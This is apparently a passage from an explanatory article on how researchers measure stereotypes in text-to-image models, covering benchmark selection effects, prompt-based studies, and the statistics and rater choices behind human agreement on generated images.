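The 52% is not a general rate of stereotyping, because the benchmark keeps only scenes in which Qwen-Image already had a default. To find them, Dai and colleagues had two VLM judges rate how stereotypical each image was on a scale from 0 to 5. For each seed, the team calculated:

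Lean = |neutral − opposite| − |neutral − stereotype|

For example, if the neutral image scored 4, the stereotype image 5 and the opposite image 1, the neutral image would be 3 points from the opposite image and 1 point from the stereotype image, so the lean would be 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype image. The team kept a scene if its average lean over the three seeds was positive for either judge, which left 1,831 of the 4,705 candidates.

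Some scenes passed this test by chance. In a random sample of the scenes that passed, 87% had a positive lean by Qwen3-VL's ratings on the original seeds, but only 61% did on three new seeds. Among rejected scenes, 9% had a positive lean on the new seeds. Weighting the 61% and 9% by the size of each group suggests that about 29% of all the candidates would lean towards the stereotype in new images. The 52% also comes from the images used for selection, so new images of the same scenes would probably give a lower figure.

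Even the full set of candidates covers only stereotypes that people had already written down, mostly ones common in the United States, so it is not a sample of what users type.

Dai and colleagues also ran the neutral prompts on two commercial models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3% of them, while Nano Banana 2 refused 21%. Nano Banana 2's refusal rate was higher for race prompts (44%) and religion prompts (30%). It refused the prompt "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order" on all three attempts.

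Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype score of the four models, 3.16 out of 5, and GPT Image 2 had the highest, 3.49. Nano Banana 2 also had the lowest score, 2.87, on a subset of 297 scenes for which every model returned at least one image, which suggests that refusing difficult prompts is not the only reason for its low average. A different judge, InternVL3, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the lowest score on that subset, so the order of the two lowest-scoring models is uncertain. The team tested explicit requests only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, so the large gap in success rates may not apply to the commercial models.

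### Attributes that an image may not reveal

One scene in IMPLICIT-Bench shows a person playing with balloons and toy cars at a birthday party. One explicit prompt specifies a person with autism, and the other specifies a person without autism. The two images need not look different, so a judge that answers "neither" may be right both times.

Dai and colleagues therefore checked which kinds of attribute their method could recover from images. If the generator can draw a contrast and the judge can detect it, both explicit prompts should succeed with the same seed, and the judge should rarely answer "neither" for neutral images. In each table cell, the first figure comes from Qwen3-VL and the second from GPT-5.4.

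| Type of stereotype | Both explicit prompts succeed | "Neither" for neutral images |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 57% / 49% | 39% / 51% |
| Gender | 53% / 44% | 27% / 44% |
| Race (StereoSet) | 35% / 27% | 52% / 67% |
| Religion | 20% / 15% | 55% / 69% |
| Socioeconomic status | 12% / 5% | 72% / 83% |
| Sexual orientation | 8% / 5% | 91% / 95% |
| Nationality | 7% / 4% | 86% / 93% |
| Disability | 6% / 4% | 87% / 96% |

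The last four types failed both checks with both judges, so a low rate of stereotypes for them means little. A failure could mean either that the generator did not draw the attribute or that the judge did not see it.

Only 151 of the 1,831 scenes belong to these four types, and leaving them out barely changes the main result. In the scenes with the strongest default, the success rates become 97.3% and 54.2%. The types that pass are not sharply separated from those that fail, though, since religion did only slightly better than socioeconomic status.

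A requested attribute may affect the picture even when a judge cannot identify it there. For example, Maurya and colleagues found darker skin in portraits of people from low-income families. Comparing two sets of images can reveal such an effect without anyone deciding whether a particular person looks poor.

### Changing the setting instead of the person

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) reversed the design by keeping the person's role fixed and changing the scene. They tested 92 roles, mostly occupations, under three conditions. Each prompt gave the role alone, as in "a photo of a dancer", or added a place and activity that were either related or unrelated to the role. They used 18 prompts per role and generated ten images per prompt with each of four models, for a total of 66,240 images. A vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, then labelled 30 features of each image, including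 sex, clothing, objects and lighting.

If a model drew nurses as women mainly because of the hospital around them, an unrelated setting should weaken the association. Every model drew nurses as women in 99% of images, dancers as women in at least 98% and mechanics as men in at least 94%. The setting made almost no difference for these roles, with each share varying between conditions by less than four percentage points on average. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples from 96,310 labels to illustrate persistent associations, so the examples do not show how often associations persist.

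The paper's main statistic is a concentration score that uses the same formula as T2ISafety's fairness score, so a higher value means less variety. Whether the score rose or fell in unrelated settings depended on how the team grouped the images. When they pooled the images for all roles, the average score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they scored each role separately and averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

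The pooled score can rise even as the score for each role falls. Suppose a model draws 90% of mechanics and 10% of nurses as men. Half of the pooled images show men, so the pooled score is 0, while each role scores 0.53. If unrelated settings made both groups 80% men, the pooled score would rise to 0.28 and each role's score would fall to 0.28. Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated settings move different roles towards a shared default without making any one role more uniform. Most of the rise also has little to do with demographics, since the scores for features of the scene, such as colour and mood, rose by 0.093 and those for people by only 0.042.

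Kolli and colleagues also report that 93% of the associations between roles and labels were stable when they reworded the prompts. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a statistical test is unlikely to detect changes in labels this rare. The average label appeared in only 1.2% of images, or about two of the 180 that each model produced for a role. Camera labels were much more common, at 23.5%, and only 65% of their associations with roles were stable.

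A high concentration score does not necessarily indicate a harmful stereotype. A model that always draws welders in gloves and one that always draws them as men could get the same score. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish between the two cases.

Matched prompts can also test what people do in the images. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to draw a bystander in six emergencies, including an apartment fire and a fall on a subway platform. When the prompts did not describe the bystander, men made up 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. When the prompts specified the bystander's sex, male bystanders helped in 61.5% of images and female bystanders in 55.6%.

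Because the prompts specify the sex, this difference cannot simply reflect who appears by default. But if each sex had one prompt per emergency, each percentage is based on about 420 images and the margin of error for the difference is nearly seven points, so the 5.9-point gap could be due to chance. The gap between young bystanders (55.6%) and older ones (64.9%) is less likely to be due to chance.

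### Photographs, storyboards and comics

A photograph of two people can leave open which of them is unreliable or creative, but a story usually has to show which one is. Park and colleagues tested this with 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt described two people without specifying which of them had a certain trait. The team requested every scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and one person labelled each image.

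The four commercial models followed the stereotype in 26% of photographs, about 36% of storyboards and 44% of comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypical interpretations. Their figures also support another reading, because images that went against the stereotype rose too, from about 12% of photographs to 37% of comics. Neutral images fell from 62% to 18%.

Among images that either followed or contradicted the stereotype, the share that followed it fell from about 69% for photographs to 54% for comics. In the English comics, the two groups were almost equal, at 42% and 41%. The comic format may mainly make the models more likely to produce an image of either kind. Stereotyped images were still more common among the comics than among the photographs.

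The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, scored close to zero for bias in every format. Park and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor prompt following, since the images often lacked the details needed to tell which person had the trait. A low score may mean only that the images showed too little detail to measure bias, as with disability in IMPLICIT-Bench.

The counts also don't capture differences in how the stories explain events. In one scene, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. The images showed the truck driver as confused or incompetent, but the optometrist as too busy. The optometrist's story is labeled as the opposite of the stereotype, even though the busy schedule excuses the failure to help.

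### The work of overriding a default

If every image has the same independent chance of success, a user needs an average of 1 divided by the success rate images to get the requested feature. At 54%, that is about 1.9 images. This formula underestimates the average when the success rate varies between scenes. If a model always succeeded in half of the scenes and never in the other half, its success rate would be 50%, but half of its users would never get the picture they wanted. Qwen-Image's repeated failure to draw a woman mover suggests that some real requests almost never succeed.

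In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), De Groote and Riccio observed how ten artists dealt with such failures. Each artist chose a subject they expected the software to stereotype or censor, then generated up to ten images with Stable Diffusion 3, describing their reasoning as they worked. The platform did not let them edit an image, so every change to the prompt produced a completely new one.

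Telling the model what to leave out often failed. An artist who wanted a realistic picture of a female AI researcher tried "No white person", "No glasses" and "No pretty face", but these features remained. Another artist asked for a gay man and repeatedly got muscular, shirtless figures, even after adding "fully clothed". He finally got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter.

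Rewording the prompt sometimes worked better. The word "kimono" led to anime-style images even in a prompt for a realistic girl. Replacing it with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic image, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

Correcting one feature could also introduce another stereotype, which de Groote and Riccio call a secondary bias. One artist asked for a tired woman serving coffee and varied only her description. The blonde women often smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and focused on their work. With so few images, the difference could be due to chance. The artists also chose subjects they expected to cause problems, so the study is better evidence of the workarounds people try than of how often they need them.

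Software could take over some of this work. One method that Dai and colleagues tested uses a language model to rewrite neutral prompts so that the images are less stereotypical. On their combined score for bias and faithfulness, which runs from 0 to 100, the original prompts scored 27.4. The rewritten prompts scored 26.6 when the language model had no further information, and 36.0 when it had a description of the relevant stereotype. When the software had to find the stereotype itself, it chose the right entry from the benchmark's list for only 40% of prompts, and the score was 30.3. Qwen3-VL produced all these scores, so the earlier caution about the choice of judge applies.

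Jiang and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and select from the images it produces. Their basic method first draws a random list of attributes from the mix the user wants, such as equal numbers of men and women. It then generates images until there is one for every item on the list. This can take many images when an attribute is rare. If women made up 2% of the movers a model generated, each woman on the list would require an average of 50 images. The method also relies on automatic labels, so if the software mislabeled Latino faces as Asian, it would reject images the user would have accepted.

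## Human ratings, scales and agreement

Researchers often check automatic labels against human ones, and some studies rely on human labels alone. But people disagree about what a generated image shows. How much they seem to disagree depends on the question and the answer options, how researchers handle disputed images, and which statistic they report.

### Questions and answer options

Researchers sometimes ask raters to choose a category, such as whether a person looks like a man or a woman. If raters must choose one of the two, they have to guess when a face is hidden or ambiguous. An "unclear" option avoids the guessing, but researchers then have to decide how to count the unclear answers. Suppose raters label 100 images of engineers, 70 as men, 18 as women and 12 as unclear. If the researchers leave out the 12, men make up 80% of the engineers. If raters have to choose, men make up 76%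 when the guesses split evenly and 82% when raters label all 12 as men because they assume an engineer must be a man.

Dai and colleagues asked twelve volunteers whether each of 100 associations from IMPLICIT-Bench was a real social stereotype, and allowed them to answer "unsure". Of their answers, 75.9% were "yes", 7.3% were "no" and 16.8% were "unsure". Leaving out the "unsure" answers would raise the share of "yes" to 91%.

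The same volunteers then rated images on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale could show that one image was more stereotyped than another, but it didn't distinguish neutral images from those that contradicted the stereotype, since both scored 0. For the stereotype that movers are men, a picture of a woman carrying boxes and a picture of a mover with a hidden face could both score 0. The team gave its VLM judges a multiple-choice question, which for this stereotype would offer "man", "woman" and "neither". This format separates the two cases but doesn't measure how strong the stereotype is.

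Kolli and colleagues used both categories and a scale to check the labels in ContextBias, their study of people in related and unrelated settings. Three paid student annotators reviewed 1,200 images in sets of ten, with each set limited to one model, one role and one type of setting. For each of 23 questions, they chose a category or wrote a short description, then used a slider from 0 to 10 to record how common that feature was in the set. This is quicker than labelling every image, but it measures agreement on the main feature of a set, which is probably easier to reach than agreement on each image.

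Raters' expectations may also affect what they see. Someone who knows the prompt was "a Latina doctor" is more likely to read an ambiguous face as Latina. Kolli and colleagues therefore hid the prompt and the model's name and shuffled the images. Dai and colleagues also shuffled their images and did not reveal which came from the neutral, stereotypical or opposite prompt, but their form stated the stereotype before showing the pictures. Raters need that information to answer the question, though it may draw their attention to details they would otherwise miss. Their scores are better evidence of how well an image fits a named stereotype than of whether ordinary viewers would notice one.

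### What happens to disputed images

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) used a common crowdsourcing protocol to study DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, both now outdated. The researchers paid three crowd workers to label each image. The workers first saw 37 example photographs with labels from FairFace, the dataset used to train the classifier of the same name. They then recorded the person's sex, racial group (from seven options) and age group (from four). A label counted as correct if at least two workers chose it. If all three gave different answers, the researchers marked the image "unclear" and excluded it.

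A majority among three workers is easy to reach. With two possible answers, three votes always produce one. Three workers guessing at random would agree on a majority label for 63% of images when choosing among four age groups, and for 39% when choosing among seven racial groups.

Excluding images without a majority label makes the workers look more reliable. Suppose three workers label the race of the people in 100 images. They all agree on 60 images, split two to one on 25 and give three different answers for 15. On average, any two workers agree on 68% of the images. Without the last 15 images, they agree on 80%, although no label has changed. The exclusion can also change the result of the audit. If "White" is the majority label for the 60 unanimous images and no others, the share of white people rises from 60% to 71%.

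Luo and colleagues had ten trained evaluators of different ethnic backgrounds label the 1,000 images used to test the judge in BIGbench, and counted the most common answer as correct. When the top two answers were fewer than three votes apart, they kept the image and had the evaluators discuss it online, without knowing one another's backgrounds, and vote again. For a question with two answers, 5–5 and 6–4 votes went to discussion, but a 7–3 vote stood.

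Discussion can correct careless mistakes, and it avoids the distortion from dropping ambiguous faces. But the second votes are no longer independent, since one confident evaluator may persuade the others. The final labels also don't show whether the first vote was 10–0 or 5–5. Readers would need to know how often a typical evaluator's first answer matched the final label to tell whether the judge's 98.6% match with this panel on race is as good as a person's.

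Dai and colleagues averaged the scores, so they did not need a rule for ties. Twelve unpaid student volunteers from their own research group each rated 300 images, three for each of 100 scenes. The average score was 3.78 for images from the stereotypical prompts, 3.17 for the neutral ones and 1.60 for the opposite ones. The neutral images were therefore much closer to the stereotype than to its opposite, as the VLM judges had also found. This is partly because the benchmark includes only scenes where the neutral images lean toward the stereotype.

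The team excluded a thirteenth volunteer, whose scores had an average correlation with the others' of 0.27 in the first half of the study and 0.30 in the second. The team had set a minimum of 0.40 in advance. The average correlation among the remaining twelve was 0.65. With the thirteenth included, it would have been about 0.59.

A rater like this may be careless, or may see the images differently from a group of colleagues. Excluding a rater is easier to justify when the correct answers are known, but there are none for how stereotyped a picture looks. Dai and colleagues had known answers in another check, where four language models classified prompts as neutral, stereotypical or the opposite. Dropping one model raised agreement from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That model had labelled 66% of the prompts correctly, while the other three had each labelled at least 81% correctly.

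The best number of raters per image depends on what the study needs to estimate. Dai and colleagues collected 3,600 ratings. If they had rated 1,200 images with three raters each, instead of 300 with twelve, the margin of error for the overall average would have been about half as large, assuming the same correlation between raters. This is because the images differed from one another more than the raters differed over any one image. Twelve raters are more useful when each image needs a precise score, such as when looking for images that a VLM judge gets wrong. A larger panel also reduces the influence of one unusually strict or lenient rater.

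### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images that two raters label the same way. This can be high even if they pay little attention, because two people who label almost everyone as a man will agree on almost every image. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall shares of labels but assigned them at random. The table shows two sets of 100 images. In each set, the raters agree on 92 images, and the eight disagreements are split evenly between the raters.

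| | Nearly all men | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "man" | 90 | 46 |
| Both raters choose "woman" | 2 | 46 |
| Raters disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each rater labels 94 people as men and 6 as women, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

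The low kappa reflects a real problem. At least one rater saw a woman in ten of the images, but both did in only two of them, so anyone studying how the model depicts women would not know which images to use. The disagreement hardly affects an estimate of the model's default, however, because both raters put the share of men at 94%. Bias studies often face this situation, since a model with a very strong default produces the kind of image set that lowers kappa.

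Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It calculates chance agreement from all the raters' answers combined, so it doesn't account for one rater choosing "woman" more often than another. In their standard forms, both kappas also count every disagreement equally. If one rater places a face in the 18–40 age group and another chooses over 60, that counts the same as if the other had chosen 40–60.

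Krippendorff's alpha can count larger differences more heavily, which suits ratings on a scale. It also works when some raters skip some images. The formula compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that would occur if the same scores were distributed at random:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Like kappa, alpha can be low simply because the images hardly differ. If nearly every picture deserves a 4, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so even a few disagreements between raters can make alpha low.

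Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether the scores are the same. Suppose one person gives three images scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the raters never agree. Alpha is 0 in the version that squares the difference between scores. The volunteers' ratings of age stereotypes had an average correlation of 0.67 but an alpha of only 0.41, possibly because the volunteers ranked the images similarly but used the scale differently. However, there were only four scenes of this type.

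Naik and Nushi compared their crowd workers' labels with those from the FairFace classifier. They used each set of labels to calculate every group's share of the images for each occupation, then correlated the two sets of shares. The correlations were at least 0.99 for sex and ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 for the racial and age groups they could test. These results support the classifier's ranking of occupations, but not the accuracy of its shares. If it had reported ten percentage points too few women in every occupation, the correlation would have been the same. The two sets of labels were also not fully independent, because the workers had learned the categories from FairFace's examples.

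### Why agreement varies between studies

Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, collected 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases from four image generators. Two people from a pool of twelve rated each picture. Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stereotypes*, had three reviewers label 1,200 pictures of anaesthesiologists. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney each generated 100 pictures for each of six roles.

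| Study | What people judged | Raters per item | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegand and colleagues | Sex | 2 | Kappa | 0.96 |
| | Race or ethnicity | 2 | Kappa | 0.90 |
| | Weight | 2 | Kappa | 0.84 |
| | Age group | 2 | Kappa | 0.79 |
| Kolli and colleagues | 23 features of image sets | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.89 |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | Race or ethnicity, by model and role | 3 | Cohen's kappa | 0.13 to 0.87 |
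| Dai and colleagues | Gender stereotypes (23 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.65 |
| | Racial stereotypes (21 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.60 |
| | Stereotypes about professions (28 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.51 |
| | Religious stereotypes (6 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.46 |
| | Stereotypes about disability (3 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.37 |
| | Stereotypes about nationality (2 scenes) | 12 | Alpha | 0.11 |

Agreement varies partly because some questions are harder than others. Deciding whether a patient looks like a woman is easier than deciding how strongly a picture reflects a stereotype about women, so a kappa of 0.96 for the first and an alpha of 0.65 for the second don't mean that one team had better raters. Disability and nationality are also harder to see in an image than sex. But the disability figure is based on only three scenes and the nationality figure on two, so a single unusual picture could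 change either considerably.

Kappa also depends on the mix of people in the images. Wiegand and colleagues' raters saw nearly equal numbers of men and women but judged about 93% of the patients to be of normal weight. These shares and the published kappas imply that the raters agreed on about 98% of the images for each attribute. Kappa is lower for weight (0.84) than for sex (0.96) mainly because weight varied so little.

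High agreement on weight is also not evidence that the labels are right, because two raters can rely on the same unreliable cue, such as round cheeks. Wiegand and colleagues advise caution because the pictures did not show the whole body and faces are a poor guide to body mass.

The widest range in the table comes from a single study, by Gisselbaek and colleagues. The kappa of 0.13 is for DALL-E 2's heads of department, whom the reviewers labelled White in 96% of their judgements. The kappa of 0.87 is for Midjourney's obstetric anaesthesiologists, with 92% labelled White. If both kappas compare White with non-White labels, the reviewers agreed about 93% of the time on the first set and 98% on the second, a much smaller difference than that between the kappas.

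But the skew can't be the whole explanation, because both sets were overwhelmingly white. The reviewers gave about 12 non-white labels in roughly 300 judgements of the heads of department, and a kappa of 0.13 implies that they mostly gave them to different people. They largely agreed on which few obstetric anaesthesiologists were non-white, perhaps because those faces were less ambiguous.

Agreement on the age of DALL-E 2's heads of department was even lower, with a kappa of 0.04. This reflects disagreement between reviewers rather than a skewed mix of labels, since they judged 57% of these people to be over 60 and 41% to be between 40 and 60. The kappa implies that two reviewers chose the same age group only about 52% of the time, hardly more than chance. Many of the faces probably looked about 60, close to the boundary between the groups. The published age shares for this role are therefore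 much less certain than its 96% share for race, despite the similarly low kappas.

The reviewers also scored each face from 1 to 7 on 13 traits. For these scores, the team used an intraclass correlation, which is high when scores differ much more between images than between raters. For DALL-E 2, it was 0.85 for "feminine" but about zero for "disgusted", because nearly all the faces scored about 1 for disgust. For "unusual", it was 0.05 with DALL-E 2 and 0.66 with Midjourney. The reviewers were the same, but some of Midjourney's images were obviously strange, so the scores varied more between images. Midjourney had apparently drawn many children when the prompt requested a pediatric anaesthesiologist, and the median score for "unusual" in that set was 6, compared with 1 for its general and cardiac anaesthesiologists.

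Gisselbaek and colleagues report that their three reviewers discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, but also that the team calculated the shares by pooling all three reviewers' assessments. The published figures seem to come from the pooled assessments, because one final label for each of 100 images can't produce a share such as 43.8%. Pooling preserves the uncertainty that a consensus would hide, but it doesn't triple the sample, since three opinions about the same picture reveal little more about the model than one does.

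The high kappa in Kolli and colleagues' study calls for caution for a different reason. Their annotators gave the same answer 91.4% of the time, and their average pairwise Cohen's kappa was 0.912. The two figures can be this close only if chance agreement was about 2%, but two people who answer a yes-or-no question at random agree half the time. The team probably pooled the answers to all 23 questions, as if "woman", "warm colours" and "standing" were options for a single question. With 23 questions and two equally common answers to each, chance agreement in the pool would be 1 in 46, or 2.2%.

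If so, correcting for chance barely changes the result. Agreement of 91.4% on a single question would give a kappa of 0.83 if two answers were equally common, but only 0.14 if chance agreement was 90%. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 implies chance agreement of about 22%, so it apparently comes from a somewhat different calculation. The annotators clearly agreed on most answers, but neither figure measures how well they agreed on sex, skin tone or any other single attribute.

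### Comparing automatic judges with people

Human agreement also provides a standard for automatic judges, but only if both are measured in the same way. In Dai and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two volunteers was 0.65. The two VLM judges that had helped select the scenes, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with the volunteers' average scores. These figures do not show that the judges agree with people better than people agree with one another, because each judge was compared with the volunteers' average, while each volunteer was compared with another individual.

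The comparison is misleading because an average of twelve scores contains much less random variation than one person's score. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of *k* others is:

*r* / √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

With *r* = 0.65 and 11 other raters, this gives about 0.79, so the two judges were about as close to the group's opinion as a typical volunteer.

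This overall result combines two very different ones. Dai and colleagues grouped race, gender, profession and age as the types easiest to see in an image, and compared them with all the others. The table also shows the result expected of one volunteer, calculated with the same formula.

| Type of stereotype | Two volunteers | One volunteer and the average of the rest (expected) | Qwen3-VL and the average | Gemma-4 and the average |
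|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to see (76 scenes) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All others (24 scenes) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The judges did slightly better than a typical volunteer on the visible types, but considerably worse on the rest, such as religion and socioeconomic status. The volunteers agreed only slightly less on these images, so human disagreement explains little of the judges' decline. A single correlation for the whole benchmark would have hidden the difference between visible and other types.

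The judges make some serious errors despite their high correlation with human ratings. Qwen3-VL ranked the stereotypical and opposite images in the reverse order from the volunteers in 12 of the 100 scenes, and Gemma-4 did so in 16. The judges also use the scale differently. Across all 1,831 scenes, Qwen3-VL gave neutral images an average score of 3.39, while Gemma-4 gave them 2.68. Because the two judges correlate similarly with human ratings, the correlations don't show which average better measures how stereotyped the images are.

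In Kolli and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini matched the human consensus on 82.6% of answers. Two annotators agreed with each other 91.4% of the time, which implies that each matched the consensus on roughly 95% of answers, partly because their own vote helped to decide it. Kolli and colleagues conclude that labelling errors are unlikely to explain their findings. That is reasonable for the strongest associations, such as the one between dancers and women, but less certain for small differences between settings, because GPT-5-mini disagreed with the consensus on about one answer in six.

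## Disagreement about what counts as a correct rendering

An agreement statistic falls whenever two raters give different answers, whether one misread the image or both looked carefully and applied different standards. Raters may call an image "correct" because the requested feature is visible, because its details are accurate, because the depiction is not a stereotype, or because the people depicted would accept it.

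### Four standards for one prompt

The table lists five images that a model might return for the prompt "a photo of a blind student in a Kenyan classroom", and how each would probably fare.

| Image | Blindness visible | Details accurate | Not a stereotype | Acceptable to blind Kenyans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student wearing a blindfold | Yes | No | No | No |
| A student in dark glasses, sitting alone with a white cane | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
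| A student reading a badly drawn Braille device beside sighted classmates | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| A student listening to the teacher, with no sign of blindness | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| A student with Braille books in a poor rural school | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

An image of a blind student in dark glasses could show a real person and still repeat a cliché about blindness. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments. Its representative had trouble finding any photograph online that avoided stereotypes such as the white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

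The image with the badly drawn Braille device is inaccurate, but blind Kenyans might prefer it to one with a flawless device. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a later study with the same organisation, reports that the organisation's representative looked for hands placed correctly on the device, sighted classmates, and a believable Kenyan setting. An image with these features would get a high rating even if the device was imperfect.

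An image of a blind student who shows no sign of blindness is a correct rendering, since many blind people look like that. But the representatives in Thieme and colleagues' study gave low ratings to images in which they could not recognise the disability.

Judging accuracy can also require knowledge that most raters lack. One generated image showed a person of short stature standing on a stepping stool at a blackboard. The image would pass a checklist of requested objects because it included the stool. A representative of a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature rated it "bad", partly because the stools her members use have an extra step, and someone could easily fall off the one in the picture.

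### Raters with different backgrounds

A team at Google tested whether people from different demographic groups judge the same images differently. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2024) reported the first results, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2025) presented the ratings as a dataset called DIVE. The designs and main figures match so closely that both papers seem to describe the same ratings, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

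The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. The team chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs: 450 for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Five reviewers trained in safety policies had already judged each pair, and the team prioritized pairs the reviewers had disagreed about.

DIVE has 637 raters from 30 groups, which combine two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings. The raters scored how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The 2024 paper gives these averages:

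| Raters | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Women gave higher scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than white raters, but scores hardly differed between generations. Both gaps shrank by more than half when raters were asked about other people's reactions instead of their own, from 0.23 to 0.09 between women and men and from 0.43 to 0.20 between Black and white raters. The groups therefore differed more in their own reactions than in what they thought would offend others. An audit that asks only one of the two questions could easily overstate or understate the difference between groups.

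These differences are modest, and raters within each group vary a great deal. A randomly chosen Black rater gives a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For women and men, the probability is 0.55.

The team also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.39 for the youngest Black raters and 1.04 for women. But overall agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. If the youngest Black raters agreed with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with one another would be about 0.33.

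Rastogi and colleagues tested how the choice of raters might change a verdict. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and compared the averages with a threshold for harm. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the others passed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per pair and the repeated draws kept reusing the same few people.

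### What the expert reviewers passed

The 2024 paper reports that the diverse raters found 25% of the images unsafe when most expert reviewers had judged them safe. The two groups disagreed most about bias. The experts also flagged some violent images that the diverse raters considered harmless.

DIVE adds a comparison with two automatic safety filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The experts and both filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%), compared with 38% of the sexual pairs and 35% of the violent ones. All three missed a large share of the bias pairs that the diverse raters judged harmful.

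The team deliberately selected disputed cases, so the 25% is not an estimate of how often experts miss harmful images in general. All five experts had flagged 44% of the images in the original collection, but only 5.5% of those in the study.

The experts also had a different task, checking images against a written policy while the diverse raters said how harmful an image seemed. A reviewer who follows the policy will pass an image containing a stereotype it doesn't cover, whatever the reviewer's background. Hiring a more varied group of experts might change little unless the policy changed too. The team had no demographic information about the experts, so it could not separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

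Rastogi and colleagues point out that people also disagree because images are more ambiguous than text. A reader knows what a writer means by "Asian man", but one viewer may see the man in a picture as Japanese, and another may be unsure of his ethnicity. Two people can disagree about whether an image stereotypes a group because they disagree about which group it shows.

### What people say about images of themselves

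Most raters in a general pool do not belong to the group in the picture. Mack (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people for *They only care to show us the wheelchair*. The participants found that the models kept producing the same few reductive types for each disability. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary of the study, the images tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely or incapable, and often emphasised the equipment more than the person.

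These patterns don't seem limited to the images in those sessions. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a statistical test in which four popular models also disproportionately depicted disabled people as wheelchair users, as elderly and as sad.

Two of the standards can conflict when an image uses a wheelchair to depict disability. IMPLICIT-Bench showed that automatic judges seldom detect a disability in an image, and a wheelchair makes one obvious. But the stereotype lies in how often wheelchairs appear, so raters who see one image at a time can't detect it. Mack's participants suggested showing several different images for each prompt, which would address this problem. The paper also discusses tensions between the participants' views.

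Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, combined a ranking task for 133 crowd workers with 14 interviews. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now outdated. Each worker saw 50 images for the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person", chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, from closest to their expectations at the top to furthest at the bottom.

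The researchers compared these rankings with a measure of how visually similar each image was to the other 49. The most typical images were not the ones people expected. The image that appeared most often in the top two rows ranked 40th for similarity, while the third most typical image often appeared at the very bottom.

The participants agreed more about which images didn't fit than about which did. Of the 133 people, 19 put the favourite in the top two rows, where about eight would have by chance. The third most typical image was put in the single bottom place by 39 people, where about three would have by chance. But the task measured expectations, and someone who expects a model to draw white men could put a white man at the top without approving of that output.

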